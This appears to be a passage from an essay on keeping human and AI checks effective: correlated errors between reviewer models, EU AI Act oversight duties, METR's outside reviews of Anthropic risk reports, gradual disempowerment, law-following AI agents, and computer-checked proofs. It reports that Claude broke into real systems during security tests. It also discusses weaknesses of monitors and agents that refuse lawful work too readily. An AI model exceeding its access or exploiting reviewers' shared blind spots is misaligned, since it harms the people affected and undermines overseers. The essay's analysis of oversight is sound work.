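Using two models from different families instead of the same one reduces the errors that both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Using two slightly more accurate models from the same family reduces them to 13.0%. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, mixing families helped even less. With one type of classifier, the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

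The last row of the table shows that if models become much more accurate, fewer errors can get past both of them even as their errors become more correlated. The second model adds less, however, so an employer should not count its approval as a fully separate check.

Other experiments are more favourable to using a different model as the checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on both solving problems and checking solutions. It measured how much more often an answer was right if the checker had accepted it. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in another family, especially in mathematics and logic. Strong models were particularly likely to accept a wrong answer that they or a closely related model had produced.

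These results are compatible with the small benefit Gorbett and colleagues found, because their models judged fixed claims that neither model had written. A model checking an answer may also favour reasoning that resembles its own, and using a reviewer from a different model family avoids some of that bias. The case for doing so is therefore strongest when an AI model wrote the draft.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may have been the better reviewer. A cheap model from another company did no better than Claude alone. Song also had to exclude some records of doubtful origin. Because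 the errors were planted, the experiment is weak evidence about Claude's blind spots in its own work.

Employers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The test reveals those 6 shared errors. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model's answers are consistent, so the test cannot show that both models are wrong. The test therefore gives a minimum count of shared errors, and models that rarely contradict themselves can pass it while sharing many.

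### A person in charge by law

The European Union's AI Act relies on people instead. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

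These articles cover knowledge of context and the power to stop the work, which the Australian officials and lawyers lacked. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation is sensible because the second person cannot copy the first. But both may see the same suggested match, and if both are tired, they may approve it for the same reasons.

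Awareness of automation bias protects against it less than one might expect. Gan and Gan cite research in which training and instructions failed to prevent the bias, even in experts. They also note that the Act does not specify how overseers stay competent when AI does the routine work. Their model predicts that an employer with a good checker may let that competence decline.

Other industries have written rules to keep workers in practice. According to Gan and Gan, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay on active duty. Operators who fall short need 40 hours of supervised work before they can return, and all operators take an operating test every year. To fly a type of aircraft, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in that type within the past 90 days. A study of 126 pilots gives such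 rules some support, since it found that recent practice predicted skill at landing by hand better than total experience did.

An equivalent rule for AI overseers could require them to decide some cases before seeing the machine's answer. This would keep them in practice, and comparing the two answers would show what the overseer and the machine each miss. The Act could allow this but doesn't require it. It also doesn't limit how many decisions each overseer handles, so an employer could double the workload and still have a competent person who is able to stop the system.

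The Act may also not apply to the kind of software that caused the worst harm in Australia. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably have excluded Robodebt's averaging formula.

### Reviewers from outside the company

Employees who check their own company's work may hesitate to embarrass it, and they often share its assumptions. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, therefore reviews the reports in which Anthropic assesses whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. In one section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, the company's own model, Claude, reviews part of the assessment. Claude may have the same limitations as an employee, so an outside human reviewer is more likely to notice something it would miss.

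In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This outside view was useful because METR reached a similar verdict for a different reason, which will stop applying if the models become capable enough.

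Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, not its underlying sources, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had no power to stop Anthropic from using or releasing a model.

METR had much better access for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), because Anthropic supplied extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. The public, however, cannot check much of the reasoning. In a report from the same work, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most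 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

Feedback from outside reviewers can also change the work. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated changes to the report. It said it would publish another if the final changes affected its opinion.

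Preparing for an outside review can catch errors too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to send to METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic wasn't gathering the transcripts to test the search, so the check was incidental.

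Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious as the four. At one minute per flagged transcript, human review would have taken about 77 years of full-time work. A small outside group cannot review that many transcripts, but it can check a sample, and its requests may lead the company to go back to files that nobody would otherwise have opened.

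### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about whole societies. They think that governments and economies have served people partly because they needed people to run them, which nobody designed as a safeguard. The argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
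2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems depend on their work.
3. If AI replaces that work, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Some existing incentives are bad for people, such as the profit in addictive content, and AI may follow them more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that grows rich from AI can use its money to influence the laws on AI.
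6. If all the systems drift away from what people want, people could permanently lose the ability to influence their future or even meet their basic needs.

For this to happen, employers, officials and customers only have to keep choosing AI because it is cheaper or better, while those who refuse lose out to those who use it. No AI system has to seize power or deceive anyone.

Most of the argument rests on the second premise. Kulveit and colleagues support it with historical evidence that states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. They argue that the importance of governments' dependence on people is hard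 to see "because we have never seen its absence".

One objection is that people would notice the change and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each system people might use to resist is itself under pressure. For example, a government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to restrain them. Another objection is that earlier technology put people out of work and still left them better off. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to more complex ones, which AI may also be able to do.

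A state's need for people's work may also matter less to their protection than some argue. Democracies pay pensions to people who have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote, and Norway remains a democracy while earning a great deal from oil. These examples suggest that elections and laws can protect people whose work the state does not need, but they are not a full test, because pensioners have working relatives and Norway still depends on its citizens' taxes and labour.

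*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in this and a related scenario, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls before AI can replace most workers, the third premise fails. The rapid progress of the past two years makes such a stall less likely but does not rule it out.

The official inquiries also give reason to doubt how much protection human staff provide. Bank employees signed thousands of affidavits without reading them, and Australian staff applied the averaging rule by hand for a year before the software was ready. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states run entirely by people have committed atrocities. Human staffing does reliably limit how fast work gets done, and before Robodebt that limit had kept the number of false debts down.

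The argument is a prediction, and no society has yet run without human labour. It is most convincing where an institution has already dropped its human steps without replacing them, as Michigan did with its fraud findings, and less convincing as a claim that nothing could replace them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but some people have proposed ways to rebuild parts of the protection that human steps provided.

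### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want to rebuild the protection that officials and soldiers provide when they refuse to break the law. AI agents trained only to be loyal, which they call "AI henchmen", might commit crimes for their users. They propose that developers train agents to refuse seriously unlawful orders, and that the law require this at least for agents in powerful government roles.

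Such an agent could stop its own part of the work, which many human subordinates can do only in theory because they fear losing their jobs. It could also apply the rule to every order, however many there were.

If 1,000 soldiers receive an unlawful order, some may refuse, and a few refusals may be enough to expose the order or delay it. A thousand copies of one AI model will tend to make the same judgment, so if the model wrongly classifies the order as lawful, nearly all of them will obey. Using several companies' models would help less than it seems to, because the models share many errors.

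The agent must also recognise that an order is unlawful. In the Robodebt case, the proposal to Cabinet said that no new law was needed, so an agent that trusted its instructions would have carried on. One that could read the legislation and the early legal advice might have refused. But an agent that refuses too readily could withhold lawful payments from people who need them. A government that wants to break the law could also order the developer to retrain the model, so the protection depends partly on who is allowed to change the model.

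The table gives a rough judgment of what each proposal supplies if it works as intended. The column on outside review refers to METR's October review.

| Property | Debate and critique | Review by another model | EU AI Act | Outside review | AI that refuses unlawful orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different misses | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Contact with the source | If added | If added | Not required | No | If added |
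| Knowledge of context | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Power to stop the work | Judge only | If added | Yes | No | Own actions only |
| Personal answerability | Judge only | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Feedback to the producer | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Practice that renews skill | No | No | Not required | Partly | No |
| Capacity that keeps pace | Mostly | Yes | Not required | No | Yes |

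The AI proposals do well on capacity, and the human ones do better on power or independence. None of them requires reviewers to consult the source, although this requirement would often be easy to add. The designers of the reviewing system Skepthical, for example, made it fetch the cited papers.

### A check that loosens in stages

A pilot in Utah shows how an employer can reduce human checking on a schedule. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments from a short list of topical options, without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

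In the first stage, the doctor can catch an error before it reaches the patient. In the later stages, the doctor can still catch it, but the patient may already have used the wrong cream. That risk seems acceptable for a short list of skin treatments, but it would not be for drugs that can kill. Restricting the list also limits the harm from errors that reviewers miss.

The early stages are likely to find common errors but can miss rare ones. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and the doctor recognises every error, the chance of finding at least one is 63% in the first 100 patients and 99% in the first 500. If 0.1% are wrong, those chances fall to 10% and 39%. So even if the doctor finds no errors in 500 patients, the error rate could still be up to about 0.6%.

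The weekly sample matters more as the number of patients grows, because the system or its patients may change. Suppose the doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate has risen to 1%. The doctor has an 18% chance of seeing an error in a given week, and a 91% chance over 12 weeks. If the system treats 1,000 patients a week, about 120 patients will have received a wrong prescription by then. The doctor would detect the problem sooner by checking a larger sample or choosing more of the unusual cases.

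These calculations hold only if the doctor notices every error, and the experiments on automation bias make that doubtful. A doctor who approves 100 prescriptions that look reasonable may also come to trust the system. The state could test the reviewers by planting a few wrong prescriptions in the sample. It could also have doctors choose a treatment before seeing the machine's choice, much as the expert in the chicken-price case judged documents blind.

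### When a machine is the better checker

A machine does the final checking in computer-checked proofs, and people have good reason to trust it. Mathematicians normally rely on referees to find mistakes in a proof, but a long proof can exhaust the referees. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries, takes up about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom Math, describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, rewrote this proof in 24 days in a form that a computer can check. The work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

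A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, however many mistakes the agents make. Unlike a second language model, it checks every line with the same rigor, can reject the whole proof because of one gap, and does not share the agents' tendency to find plausible arguments convincing, because it has not learned from the same text.

People still have to check that the computer has proved the intended theorem. If someone enters a wrong definition, the checker may accept a correct proof of a different theorem. But reading the definitions and the final statement takes far less work than reading 15,000 pages, so experts can concentrate on the part that needs their judgment.

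Most documents do not have rules like these. No program can prove that a reporter quoted somebody fairly or that a patient described a symptom correctly. But software can check parts of many documents against something outside the text, such as a table's totals against arithmetic. ICLR checked references this way, and people confirmed what the software flagged.

Some people would say that employers should replace the human steps wherever a machine does measurably better, and a good deal of evidence supports them. Technology-assisted review did better overall than people alone in the Enron exercise. Fewer serious medication errors got through once doctors typed their own orders, even though this removed the people who had copied the orders. The best language models found a much larger share of planted errors than the BMJ's referees had, though in different papers. Few of the old human steps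 had ever had their detection rates measured.

Shared errors alone do not justify rejecting this view. Suppose a model finds 70% of the errors in documents that people wrote but only 45% in documents that a similar model wrote. It would still catch more of the errors in the model-written documents than a human reader who finds 30% of them.

The comparison changes if an organization can keep both the model and the human reader. Together they would let through 38.5% of the errors if their misses were independent. Whether that improvement is worth a salary depends on what the errors cost and on what the person can do that the model can't. A person who only rereads the same text may add little, but one who phones the employer for the payslips, as the Australian compliance officers did, can find errors that rereading wouldn't reveal.
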